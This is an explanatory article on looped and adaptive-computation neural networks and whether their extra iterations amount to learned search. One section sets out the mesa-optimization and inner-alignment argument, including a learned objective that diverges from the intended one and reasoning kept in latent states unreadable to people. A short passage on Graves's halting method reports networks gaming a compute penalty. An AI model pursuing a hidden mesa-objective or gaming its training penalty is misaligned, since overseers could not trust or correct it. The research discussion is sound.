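# Recurrent-depth and adaptive-computation networks: does extra iteration produce learned search?

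## Extra computation without a prescribed planning method

A recurrent-depth network is a neural network that runs the same layers several times on one input before answering. In an adaptive-computation network, the number of repetitions also varies with the input. Researchers have used such networks on mazes, puzzles and board games, and more recently to generate text. The design does not prescribe a planning method, yet some of these networks solve harder problems than any in their training when given more repetitions. Researchers disagree about what the repetitions compute, and most sharply about whether training can turn repetition into search, in which a system tries out possibilities and keeps the good ones.

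### Why the number of steps matters

An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does thousands of calculations at once, but it needs the output of the layer before it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can happen in sequence. A network with 20 layers takes 20 steps whether a maze is easy or hard.

Long mazes can require more computation than that cap allows. Suppose each layer combines information only from a square of the maze and its immediate neighbours, as in many image-processing networks. Information about the exit then spreads one square per layer, so after 20 layers it cannot have reached a square 50 steps away, however the network is trained.

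The number of steps needed grows at a rate that depends on the network as well as the problem. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every position can use information directly from every other. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares transformers with networks that pass messages only along a graph's links. The task is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether the links join all the nodes into one connected graph. The depth of the message-passing networks has to grow as a power of the graph's size, while a transformer's depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of that size.

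Still, logarithmic growth is growth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can solve connectivity for graphs of every size if a block of its middle layers repeats about log *n* times on an input of length *n*. Under standard conjectures of complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do so. The practical bite is smaller than it sounds. By their calculation 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. (These are results about which weights exist, and training may not find them.)

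Other problems may allow no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) conjectures that sequential decision problems, the motion of many interacting bodies and mathematical question answering are inherently serial, meaning that each step depends on the result of an earlier one and can't be skipped without losing correctness. The hypothesis concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances in practice or get close enough to the right answer.

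Repeating a block of layers gives a network more steps of computation without adding layers. Each pass through the block is an *iteration*, and the array of numbers that the network carries from one iteration to the next is its *latent state*. If *h*ₜ is the latent state after *t* iterations and *f* is the block, then *h*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₜ). *Weight sharing* here means that every iteration uses the same learned numbers, so *f* stays the same.

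*Effective depth* is the number of layers the input passes through, counting reused layers each time they run. With *p* layers before the repeated block, *r* layers in it, *q* layers after it and *T* iterations, the effective depth is *p* + *rT* + *q*. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) used a network with one layer before the block, four in it and three after. With ten iterations, its effective depth is 1 + 4 × 10 + 3 = 44 layers, though it stores weights for only eight.

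Since *T* is not built into the weights, a user can raise it after training. This allows a kind of *extrapolation* in which a network solves problems harder than any in training by running more iterations. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations, then tested them on 13 × 13 mazes. Without further training, the networks solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 iterations and more than 70% with 25.

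### Search on a six-node graph

A network that runs for more iterations on a maze is not necessarily searching for longer. *Search* means generating alternatives, evaluating them against a goal, and using the results to decide what to keep or try next. *Planning* means choosing present actions using a representation of future actions and their results. The two often go together but need not. For example, someone trying keys in a lock one by one is searching without much of a plan, while a driver on a memorised route follows a plan without searching.

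Breadth-first search is the textbook example. In a graph with six nodes, A to F, and five links (A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E and E–F), the task might be to get from A to F. The algorithm starts at A. At each step it adds every neighbour of the nodes it has reached so far and records which node led to each new one.

| Step | New nodes | All nodes reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | B, C | A, B, C |
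| 2 | D, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | F | A, B, C, D, E, F |

At step 3 the algorithm finds the goal, F, and stops. Its notes trace the route backward from F to E to C to A. Until then, the branch through B and D was still a possible route. The algorithm evaluates each node only by checking whether it is F, but this crude test determines when to stop and which branch to keep.

Without the goal check and the notes, the procedure still reaches the same nodes in the same order, but it only spreads from node to node and compares nothing. Seeing this pattern grow inside a network's latent state is therefore not enough to show that the network is searching. A correct route is not enough either, because dead-end filling gives the same answer by blocking off D and then B until only the route remains.

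The number of iterations is also an unreliable guide to what a network is computing. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer in which every iteration triples the distance that information has covered. The input already contains the direct links, so a single iteration carries information across the three links from A to F, while breadth-first search needs three steps.

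### Time without a procedure

Some systems have a planning procedure built in. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of its game and runs a hand-written tree search over that model. Other systems build the procedure less explicitly into the network's architecture. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that learn their weights through training but have a structure that people designed to mirror search trees, forward simulations or dynamic programming (working out the value of each position from the values of its neighbours).

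Ordinary fixed-depth networks are at the opposite extreme, with one pass through the layers and no extra computation to spend on a hard case.

Some networks fall between these extremes. They can run extra computation but have no built-in planning procedure, so any search they perform is learned. Examples include deep thinking networks, looped transformers, and the network that Guez and colleagues assembled from standard recurrent parts and trained by trial and error on puzzle games.

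On a grid navigation task, a built-in planning method sped up early learning but gave no lasting advantage. Guez and colleagues compared their general-purpose network with a value iteration network, whose structure mirrors dynamic programming, at finding a path across a 32 × 32 grid of obstacles. After a million training steps, the value iteration network solved 80% of the grids and the general-purpose network solved 30%. After ten million, they solved 97% and 99%, respectively.

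Guez and colleagues used behaviour to judge whether their general-purpose network planned. They proposed that a planner should generalise across a huge range of situations, learn from modest amounts of data and do better with extra thinking time, and their network did all three. They had a decent reason to leave mechanism out of the definition, since it would seem odd to insist that a network does not plan if it has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. But the imitation has been checked only in the situations somebody has tested, and two mechanisms that agree in all of those can still behave differently in a new one.

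### What learned search would mean for alignment

That possibility is why the question matters to AI safety researchers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A system's behaviour alone does not make it an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If the trained model is itself an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective.

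Programmers write the training objective, but training selects the mesa-objective, and only through the behaviour it produces. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the two to match. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which during training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

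Why expect training to produce search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let *P* be the total optimization that training can supply, and let *N* be the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let *x* be the optimization that the learned model performs on the spot, and *f*(*x*) what it costs training to produce a model that can do that much. Training then favours the *x* that maximizes

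(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Tuning done in advance is divided among all *N* situations, while work done on the spot goes entirely into the current one. As an invented example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and the ability to do 10 units of search in each situation uses 100 of *P*. With 10 situations, a model without search gets 1,000/10 = 100 units per situation, and a model with search also gets 900/10 + 10 = 100. With 100 situations, the model without search gets 1,000/100 = 10, and the model with search gets 900/100 + 10 = 19.

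Recurrent depth affects this model in two ways. The computation available at runtime limits *x*, and more iterations raise that limit. Weight sharing pushes training toward compact solutions, and a general method for solving any maze can be described more briefly than a list of turns for one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues say that both weight sharing and the ability to store intermediate results favour mesa-optimizers. They suggest that hard-coding search would reduce the need for learned search and might also let programmers specify the objective directly. A network given extra iterations but no prescribed search procedure gets neither benefit, and its intermediate work stays in latent states instead of in text that a person could read.

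None of this shows that search will appear. The toy model assumes that training can find a searching network if one would perform better. But training proceeds by small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. Their argument gives a reason to look for search inside recurrent networks, but whether it is there is an empirical question.

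### Four criteria for search

Looking requires some agreement on what would count, and there isn't much. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and presented the search-based definition as one among several. Four working criteria make a usable yardstick:

1. The latent state represents alternatives, meaning at least two candidate moves, routes or answers, whether side by side or one after the other.
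2. The network evaluates them, so that some quantity in the latent state tracks how well each candidate serves a goal.
3. The evaluation causally affects the choice. When a researcher alters the evaluation on purpose, the choice changes to match.
4. More iterations extend the process, so that candidates reach further ahead or grow in number.

The first three stay close to the conditions for planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025): an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The fourth is the thinking-time test of Guez and colleagues, which is weak on its own. For example, after training with three iterations on four-node paths, the transformer of Yang and colleagues handles 16-node paths perfectly at six iterations (and fails with fewer or more). The extra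 iterations clearly help, but the mathematics of this network is known, and it spreads information about links without scoring any candidate.

A trained agent can also meet some of the criteria without meeting others. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. They found a plan in its latent state, and showed that altering the plan altered the moves and that the plan improved with more computation. However, they could not find any value attached to competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best.

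Some researchers would accept weaker evidence of search. Bush and colleagues saw plans in a similar agent spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, over many squares at once, and likened this to "parallelized bidirectional search". In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study. They found the same spreading, along with a way of pruning routes that hit obstacles and a competition in which the stronger of two routes suppresses the other. They concluded from this that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Under the four criteria, that claim depends on the pruning and the competition, because spreading alone doesn't evaluate routes.

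There are four competing views of what the iterations compute. The first is that training finds a scalable algorithm, which extra iterations run for longer. The second is that the iterations settle on an answer, with the latent state moving toward a stable point whatever route it takes there. The third is that repetition is plain extra depth, giving more layers of processing for the same number of weights. The fourth is that repetition can become planning, in which the network represents future actions and uses their expected results to choose what to do now. These views overlap more than their supporters sometimes acknowledge. Breadth-first search, for example, is a search, but it is also an algorithm that works on graphs of any size, and it settles, since a fourth step on the graph above would add no node.

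## How a network is built to reuse its own layers

The four views disagree about networks that share one basic design. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, write it in two lines:

*u*ⱼ = *T*(*u*ⱼ₋₁, *d*), for *j* = 1, 2, …, *K*

output = *P*(*u_K*)

Here *d* is the problem, such as a picture of a maze, and *u* is the latent state. *T* is the shared block of layers, which takes the current state and the problem and returns a new state of the same shape. After *K* iterations the *readout* *P*, a few final layers with weights of their own, turns the last state into an answer. The simpler rule *h*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₜ) has no *d* in it, so under that rule the problem can enter only through the starting state. (Equilibrium networks use the same *T* but have no *K*. Their output is *P* applied to a state that *T*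 leaves unchanged.)

A designer chooses the kind of layers in *T*, the starting state *u*₀ and how *d* enters, and training sets the weights.

### Deep thinking networks

The deep thinking networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues are image-processing networks that repeat a block of layers in the middle. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) gives the dimensions of the version that solves mazes. The input is a grid of pixels with three colour values each. One convolutional layer, which computes each pixel's new values from the 3 × 3 patch around it, turns the three values into 128. The repeated block has four more such layers and outputs a grid of the same size, again with 128 values per pixel. Three readout layers then reduce the 128 values to 32, then to 8 and finally to 2, which are scores for "on the path" and "off the path".

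Each layer applies the same weights to every patch, so a network trained on small mazes can take a larger one as input without modification. Information travels one pixel per layer, so an iteration of four layers moves it four pixels. The only training target is the finished solution, with no target for the grid's contents at intermediate steps.

In the original version, the network receives the maze only once, through the first layer. Bansal and colleagues added what they call recall, better known as *input injection*. Before each iteration, they attach the original image to the latent state, and an extra convolutional layer reduces the combination back to 128 values per pixel. Each iteration then has five layers, so *K* iterations give an effective depth of 1 + 5*K* + 3. They used 2,000 iterations, or 10,004 layers, for 201 × 201 mazes.

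### The Universal Transformer

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to text. A standard transformer holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes all the vectors through a stack of different layers. The Universal Transformer applies a single layer repeatedly instead.

Let *H*ᵗ be the table of token vectors after *t* iterations, and let *S*ᵗ be a fixed code that marks each token's position and the number of the current iteration. With *X*ᵗ = *H*ᵗ⁻¹ + *S*ᵗ, one iteration is

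*A*ᵗ = LayerNorm(*X*ᵗ + Attention(*X*ᵗ))

*H*ᵗ = LayerNorm(*A*ᵗ + Transition(*A*ᵗ)).

Attention mixes information between tokens. The transition is a small network that, in its simplest form, processes each token separately. LayerNorm rescales the vectors to keep them from becoming too large or too small. The network updates all the tokens at once and then repeats the process, so the number of sequential steps doesn't depend on the length of the text, as it does in older recurrent networks that process one token at a time.

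The code *S*ᵗ lets the layer behave differently at iteration 2 and iteration 5 even though the weights are the same. This is useful if the network always runs six iterations, but it becomes a problem if the network later has to run sixty. A later team gave a repeated block its iteration number and got models that could not extrapolate.

The encoder, the half of the network that processes the input text, receives the problem only through the starting table *H*⁰. Dehghani and colleagues also built a version with a halting rule, in which different tokens can stop changing at different times.

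### Huginn: a loop between entry and exit layers

That later team was Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, who trained Huginn-3.5B, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters (learned numbers). It has three parts: entry layers, which they call the prelude, a looped core and exit layers, the coda. For an input text *x* and *r* iterations,

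*e* = Prelude(*x*)

*s*₀ = random noise

*s*ᵢ = Core(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1, …, *r*

next-token probabilities = Coda(*s*ᵣ).

This design follows the general form, with the core as *T* and the coda as *P*. The problem *d* that enters at each iteration is the prelude's encoding *e* instead of the raw text. Each token's state and encoding have 5,280 numbers each. A learned matrix reduces the combined 10,560 numbers to 5,280 before the core's layers run.

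The prelude has two layers, the core four and the coda two. The effective depth is therefore 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers at 16 iterations and 132 at 32. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 passes through it take roughly as much computation as one pass through 48 billion parameters. Adding the other parts brings the total to 50 billion, which Geiping and colleagues give as the size of an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation.

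Geiping and colleagues explain looping only the middle layers by citing studies of ordinary language models, in which the first and last layers do noticeably different work from the rest, while the middle layers are largely interchangeable. If the middle layers can swap places, one set of them, applied repeatedly, can plausibly replace many.

### Ouro: the whole stack in a loop

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ouro models, which pass the token vectors through a complete transformer stack, feed the result back in at the bottom and repeat. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger 48, so four iterations give effective depths of 96 and 192. Only the steps that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token probabilities (the readout) are outside the loop, and the input enters only once, at the start. Zhu and colleagues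 applied the readout at every iteration during training, so each pass has to produce a usable prediction.

| Network | Layers before, in and after the block | Starting state | When the problem enters | Iterations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep thinking network with recall | 1, 5, 3 | encoded problem | every iteration | up to 30 |
| Universal Transformer (encoder) | 0, 1, 0 | token vectors | start only | fixed, or set by a halting rule |
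| Huginn-3.5B | 2, 4, 2 | random noise | every iteration | random, averaging about 32 |
| Ouro | 0, 24 or 48, 0 | token vectors | start only | 8 at first, then 4 |

Huginn and Ouro differ in size, data and training, so their published scores don't show which design is better. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models of both kinds on the same data. Each model stored 28 layers and reused them to run 112 in total. The Ouro-style models ran all 28 layers four times, while the Huginn-style models ran the first 8 once, the middle 12 eight times and the last 8 once. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

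Moving the loop to the middle helped most on mathematics. Scores rose from 20.8% to 32.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 55.0% to 62.0% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Scores on tests of stored knowledge did not improve consistently. Starting from random noise instead of the encoded input made no consistent difference, but Huang and colleagues did not test more iterations than in training, which is where a random start is supposed to help. The complete Huginn design scored higher than the complete Ouro design on all ten tests.

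### Keeping the problem in view

Whether extra iterations do any good depends largely on choices made before or during training, and input injection is the best studied of these.

A made-up network whose state is a single number shows why injecting the problem at every step might matter. Its block averages the state *u* with the problem *d*, so that *T*(*u*, *d*) = (*u* + *d*)/2. If *u* starts at 0 and *d* is 8, the states are 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on toward 8. If *d* is 2, they approach 2. Now suppose there is no injection, and the state starts at *d* and is halved at each step. From 8 the states are 4, 2, 1, and from 2 they are 1, 0.5, 0.25. Both approach 0, so the difference between the two problems gradually disappears.

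Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proved a general version of this. Without injection, *T* is the same function for every problem, so all problems share the same fixed points (states that another iteration leaves unchanged). Labovich shows that such a network cannot make its fixed points depend strongly on the input. With injection and a suitably placed normalisation step, there is a regime where training is stable and the fixed points attract nearby states and shift smoothly as the problem changes.

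Bansal and colleagues let a network with recall solve a maze, reset its whole latent state to zero after 50 iterations, and let it continue. It solved the maze again. A network without recall could not do this because it kept the maze only in its latent state.

The case for injection is weaker in language models. Huang and colleagues found that it raised scores by 6.6 points on a mixed set of reasoning tasks and by 4 to 5 points on two coding tests, but lowered them by 3.6 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on GSM8K. They suggest, but have not tested, that the repeated input may keep pulling the state back toward the input when a calculation needs to move on from it. They trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports that several forms of injection changed average accuracy in looped versions of existing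 models by between −0.55 and +0.45 points, about as much as it varies when the same model is retrained from a different random seed.

These results don't contradict the maze experiments. The language models ran only eight and four iterations. A state can probably retain most of its initial information over that few iterations, but probably not over 2,000.

How models inject the input is also still changing. Huginn concatenates the state and the input, while other models add them, computing *Mu* + *q*, where *u* is the old state, *q* is the encoded input and *M* controls how much of the old state survives. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) points out that with plain addition, part of the old state may lie along *q* and so amplify or cancel it. It proposes removing that part before adding, so that the input arrives at the same strength every time.

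### Training for an unknown number of iterations

A network that always runs the same number of iterations in training can come to depend on that number. It might put the answer into readable form only at iteration 30. Ouro, which was trained with four iterations, may be an example. Zhu and colleagues report that its larger reasoning version scored 76% on a set of olympiad problems at four iterations and 39% at eight. The lack of input injection could also explain the drop.

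Geiping and colleagues randomized the number of iterations throughout Huginn's training. They drew *τ* from a normal distribution with mean log(32) − ⅛ and standard deviation ½, then drew *r* from a Poisson distribution with mean *e*^*τ* and added 1. Most draws fall below 32, but the distribution has a long tail, and by this formula roughly one draw in twenty exceeds 64. The core's state therefore has to be usable after almost any number of passes.

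Training with random iteration counts did not guarantee that the network would use its iterations. In the first attempt to train Huginn at full scale, every token ended up with the same latent state. In the second, the core learned to ignore the incoming state, and the model predicted text equally well with 1 iteration and with 32. The third attempt used a different arrangement of normalisation steps and a lower learning rate, and it worked. At small scale, almost every arrangement had trained well.

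Long loops are also hard to train because of *backpropagation*, which works backward from the error through every layer to calculate how each weight should change. It needs the intermediate results of every layer, so memory use grows with each iteration. The calculated changes can also become unstable as they pass repeatedly through the same weights. Zhu and colleagues began with eight iterations, saw sudden jumps in the error and cut the number to four. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes another remedy, a gate that is initially biased toward keeping the state as it was, so that each iteration changes little early in training.

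Geiping and colleagues avoided most of the memory use by backpropagating through only the last eight iterations. In a run of 32, the first 24 only prepare a state, and training keeps intermediate results for 8 × 4 = 32 core layers instead of 128. The prelude still learns, because its output enters each of the last eight iterations directly. Since all iterations use the same weights, a change calculated from the last eight also alters the first 24. However, if something done at iteration 5 helps only at iteration 30, the gradient can't trace the connection. The network may still learn a long procedure, but this training favours procedures in which every short stretch of iterations brings the answer closer.

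### Progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues made that preference explicit. Their *progressive loss* trains the network to improve on a half-finished solution without any sign of how long it has already been running. Let *m* be the largest number of iterations in training, 30 in their main experiments. For each batch of problems the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw *n* at random from 0 to *m* − 1, and *k* from 1 to *m* − *n*.
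2. Run *n* iterations without keeping anything for backpropagation.
3. Treat the resulting state as a fresh start, run *k* more iterations, and measure the error of the answer. This is *L*(progressive).
4. Separately, run all *m* iterations from the beginning and measure the error again. This is *L*(max).
5. Adjust the weights to reduce

*L* = (1 − *α*) · *L*(max) + *α* · *L*(progressive).

With *n* = 12 and *k* = 7, for example, the network starts from the output of 12 iterations, good or bad, and has 7 more to reach the solution. Next time it may start from the output of 3 iterations and have 20 more. A computation that works only at iteration 5 is of little use, because nothing reliably indicates which iteration is the fifth.

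The weight *α* needs tuning for each task. Bansal and colleagues used 1 for prefix sums (whether each running total of a string of bits is odd or even), 0.5 for chess puzzles and 0.01 for mazes. Even at 0.01, the progressive term raised the average accuracy of networks with recall from 83% to 97% on mazes far larger than those in training. On prefix sums, networks with recall reached the same final accuracy with or without the term, but took about twice as many iterations without it.

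The random starting point also helps. When Bansal and colleagues fixed *n* at 0, so that the network always started from the beginning but still ran for a random length, accuracy on 512-bit strings was 90%, compared with 97% with random *n*. Recall mattered more than the training method, since no method produced a network that could solve the large mazes without it.

### What an extra iteration costs

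An extra iteration adds no parameters, but it takes time. Iteration 10 depends on the result of iteration 9, so the two cannot run in parallel on the same state. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), *R* passes through a block in standard looping take *R* times as long as one pass and need *R* times the memory for keys and values.

Keys and values are vectors that a transformer computes for each token at each layer, and attention uses them to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model stores them in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them for every new token. A looped layer produces different keys and values at every iteration, so the cache stores a separate set for each iteration, as it would for separate layers.

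In Huginn, each effective layer caches one key and one value per token, or 2 × 5,280 numbers. At two bytes per number, 132 effective layers need about 2.8 megabytes per token. The cache for a text of 4,096 tokens therefore takes about 11.4 gigabytes, compared with about 7 gigabytes for the model's weights. With a single iteration, the cache for the same text would take about 0.7 gigabytes.

Much of this is avoidable. Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a fixed number of cache slots per token and let later iterations overwrite earlier ones. With 16 slots, iteration 17 overwrites the entry from iteration 1. Overwriting them did not lower scores on a conversation test or on GSM8K, although the model had never been trained that way.

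Cache sharing is more limited in Ouro. While the model processes the prompt, it needs the caches of all four iterations, and sharing them lowers its GSM8K score by more than 10 points. Zhu and colleagues found that the last iteration's cache is enough during text generation, with a GSM8K score of 78.85% against 78.92% for the full cache. Keeping only the first iteration's cache lowers the score to 18.73%.

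The delay from looping is harder to remove. *LoopCoder-v2* overlaps the iterations of neighbouring tokens. At its second iteration, a token receives the first-iteration state of the token before it instead of its own. This keeps the delay close to that of a single pass, but each state arrives one position out of place. On a test of real software repairs, a model without looping scored 43.0%, one with two iterations scored 64.4%, and one with three scored 27.6%. Yang and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that the misalignment does about the same damage at every iteration, while each new iteration brings less benefit.

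### More iterations or more words

Language models can also spend extra computation on a hard question by writing out a *chain of thought* before answering. Each token they write requires another full pass through the network, so a longer text means more sequential steps. Chain of thought differs from layer reuse in what each step passes to the next.

In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return from the top to the bottom only through the written token. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so the choice of one token carries at most 16 bits. An iteration inside a token instead sends the whole state of 5,280 numbers back to the start of the core, without reducing it to a word. Geiping and colleagues' reasons for building the model include that writing everything down is wasteful, and that training on chains of thought requires worked examples, while a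 recurrent-depth model can learn from ordinary text.

The latent state normally lasts for only one token. Huginn starts each new token from fresh noise and uses the cache to access what it computed for earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two iterations per token. *Turbo Connection* (2026) extends this to a network that is recurrent across tokens instead of within them, passing information from higher layers at earlier tokens to lower layers at later ones. Adding depth this way slows training less than it does in a Universal Transformer, because a Universal Transformer has to repeat its iterations for every token.

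A model can also combine written reasoning with repeated use of its layers. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro on about 8.3 million examples, mostly of mathematics and code, to make versions that write out their reasoning and run four iterations per token.

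## How a network decides when to stop

Running every input for the same number of iterations wastes computation on easy inputs and may leave hard ones unfinished. A *halting rule* determines when to stop, so the number of iterations can vary between inputs. Some halting rules are simple tests that a researcher adds after training, while others have their own learned weights. Learning a halting rule is awkward because training changes weights by small amounts, and a small change usually leaves the number of iterations unchanged.

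### Adding up halting scores

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, got around this by blending the outputs of several iterations. The method lets a network that reads a sequence one item at a time update its state several times on each item. At every update, an extra output gives a halting score between 0 and 1. The network stops updating on an item once the scores for that item add up to at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant such as 0.01.

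Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops at the third update. The weights must add up to 1, so the last update's weight is the *remainder*, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, instead of its score of 0.4. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the outputs after each update, the final output is 0.3*y*₁ + 0.5*y*₂ + 0.2*y*₃. The network blends its states in the same way before it moves on to the next item.

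Without some penalty, the network would keep updating as long as it could. Graves therefore adds a *ponder cost* to the training loss. This cost is the number of updates plus the remainder, or 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 in the example. A weight *τ* sets how much it matters compared with errors.

Training can reduce the remainder smoothly. If the second score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the remainder falls to 0.1 and the cost to 3.1. But when the second score reaches 0.69, the total reaches 0.99 after two updates, so the network stops there and the cost drops suddenly from about 3.01 to 2 + 0.7 = 2.7. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots such jumps. Graves ignores them during training by treating the number of updates as fixed and reducing only the remainder.

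The method worked well on parity. Each input was a list of 64 numbers, with between 1 and 64 of them set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0. The network had to tell whether the number of 1s was odd. Without adaptive computation, it got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With *τ* at 0.03 or lower, the average error was below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries.

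The number of updates did not always match the problem's difficulty. On a task that chained up to ten logic gates, some networks used more than ten updates for a single gate, the easiest case. The results also depended heavily on *τ*, and Graves had no principled way to choose it.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the scores with probabilities. At each step *n* the network produces a prediction *ŷ*ₙ and a number *λ*ₙ, the probability of stopping at that step if it has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step *n* is then

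*p*ₙ = *λ*ₙ × (1 − *λ*₁) × (1 − *λ*₂) × … × (1 − *λ*ₙ₋₁).

For *λ* = 0.2, 0.5 and 1, this gives:

| Step | Probability of reaching it | *λ* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The expected number of steps is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2.

Training computes the error of the prediction at every step and averages the errors using these probabilities. If the errors were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected error would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.38. The full loss is

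*L* = Σ *p*ₙ × error(*ŷ*ₙ) + *β* × KL(*p* ‖ prior).

The KL term measures how far *p* is from a *geometric prior*, the distribution produced by stopping with the same probability *λ*ₚ at every step. The prior's average is 1/*λ*ₚ steps. With *λ*ₚ = 0.5 and a limit of three steps, the prior is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the KL term for the example is about 0.19. Banino and colleagues set *β* to 0.01, so the penalty would be about 0.002. They intend it to discourage runs much longer than the prior's average and to keep some probability on every step, so that training keeps exploring different lengths.

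PonderNet fixes several weaknesses of Adaptive Computation Time, which outputs a weighted average of its predictions. That average may be an answer that no step produced. If half the weight is on "left" and half on "right", for example, the average is useless. PonderNet randomly stops at each step with probability *λ*ₙ and outputs the prediction from the step where it stops. Its expected number of steps also changes smoothly with every *λ*, so training does not have to ignore jumps in the number of steps.

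Graves had considered the same probability formula in a footnote and found that networks exploited it. They put most of the stopping probability on the first step, kept computing, and made the last output so large that it dominated the average despite its tiny weight. This let them run a long computation while being penalized for a short one. The trick fails in PonderNet because the training loss averages errors instead of outputs, so a bad prediction at step 1 adds a lot to the loss if *p*₁ is high, however large the later outputs are.

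PonderNet is also easier to set up, because 1/*λ*ₚ is a guess at how many steps the task needs, and the guess doesn't have to be accurate. On parity with 64 numbers, Banino and colleagues found that the network failed only with *λ*ₚ = 0.9, a guess of about one step. With *λ*ₚ = 0.1, a guess of ten steps, it still ended up using about three.

In the test where training and test inputs had the same range of lengths, PonderNet was more accurate than Adaptive Computation Time and used fewer steps. For the extrapolation test, Banino and colleagues used lists of 96 numbers. They trained the networks on lists with 1 to 48 nonzero entries and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet's accuracy was almost perfect, while Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance.

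PonderNet averaged about five steps on the longer lists, compared with about three in the 64-number test. Banino and colleagues take this as evidence that it adapts its computation to the complexity of the task. However, the two averages come from networks trained separately on lists of different sizes, so they don't show, as Graves's parity results do, that one network takes more steps when its input gets longer.

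On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, Banino and colleagues compared PonderNet with a Universal Transformer that used Adaptive Computation Time, keeping the underlying transformer the same. Both solved all 20 tasks, with average errors of 0.15% for PonderNet and 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, a difference well within the variation between runs. PonderNet used far fewer computation steps, 1,658 compared with 10,161. It also did better on a test of indirect association, which pairs picture A with B and B with C, then requires the network to match A with C. PonderNet got 97.9% right, compared with 85.6% for the Universal Transformer.

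### Why learned gates collapse

Ouro's *exit gate* uses PonderNet's formula but makes no random draws. It adds up the probabilities *p*ₙ and stops when the total reaches a threshold *q*. With the probabilities in the table above, the network stops at step 2 if *q* = 0.5 and at step 3 if *q* = 0.7. A user can change *q* after training to trade accuracy for speed.

PonderNet's loss multiplies the error at step *n* by *p*ₙ, so any step that the gate favours also gets more training. Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop. Later iterations start with slightly lower errors, so the gate shifts toward them. The extra training lowers their errors further, until the gate always selects the last iteration. Zhu and colleagues replaced the geometric prior, which favours stopping early, with one that gives every step equal probability.

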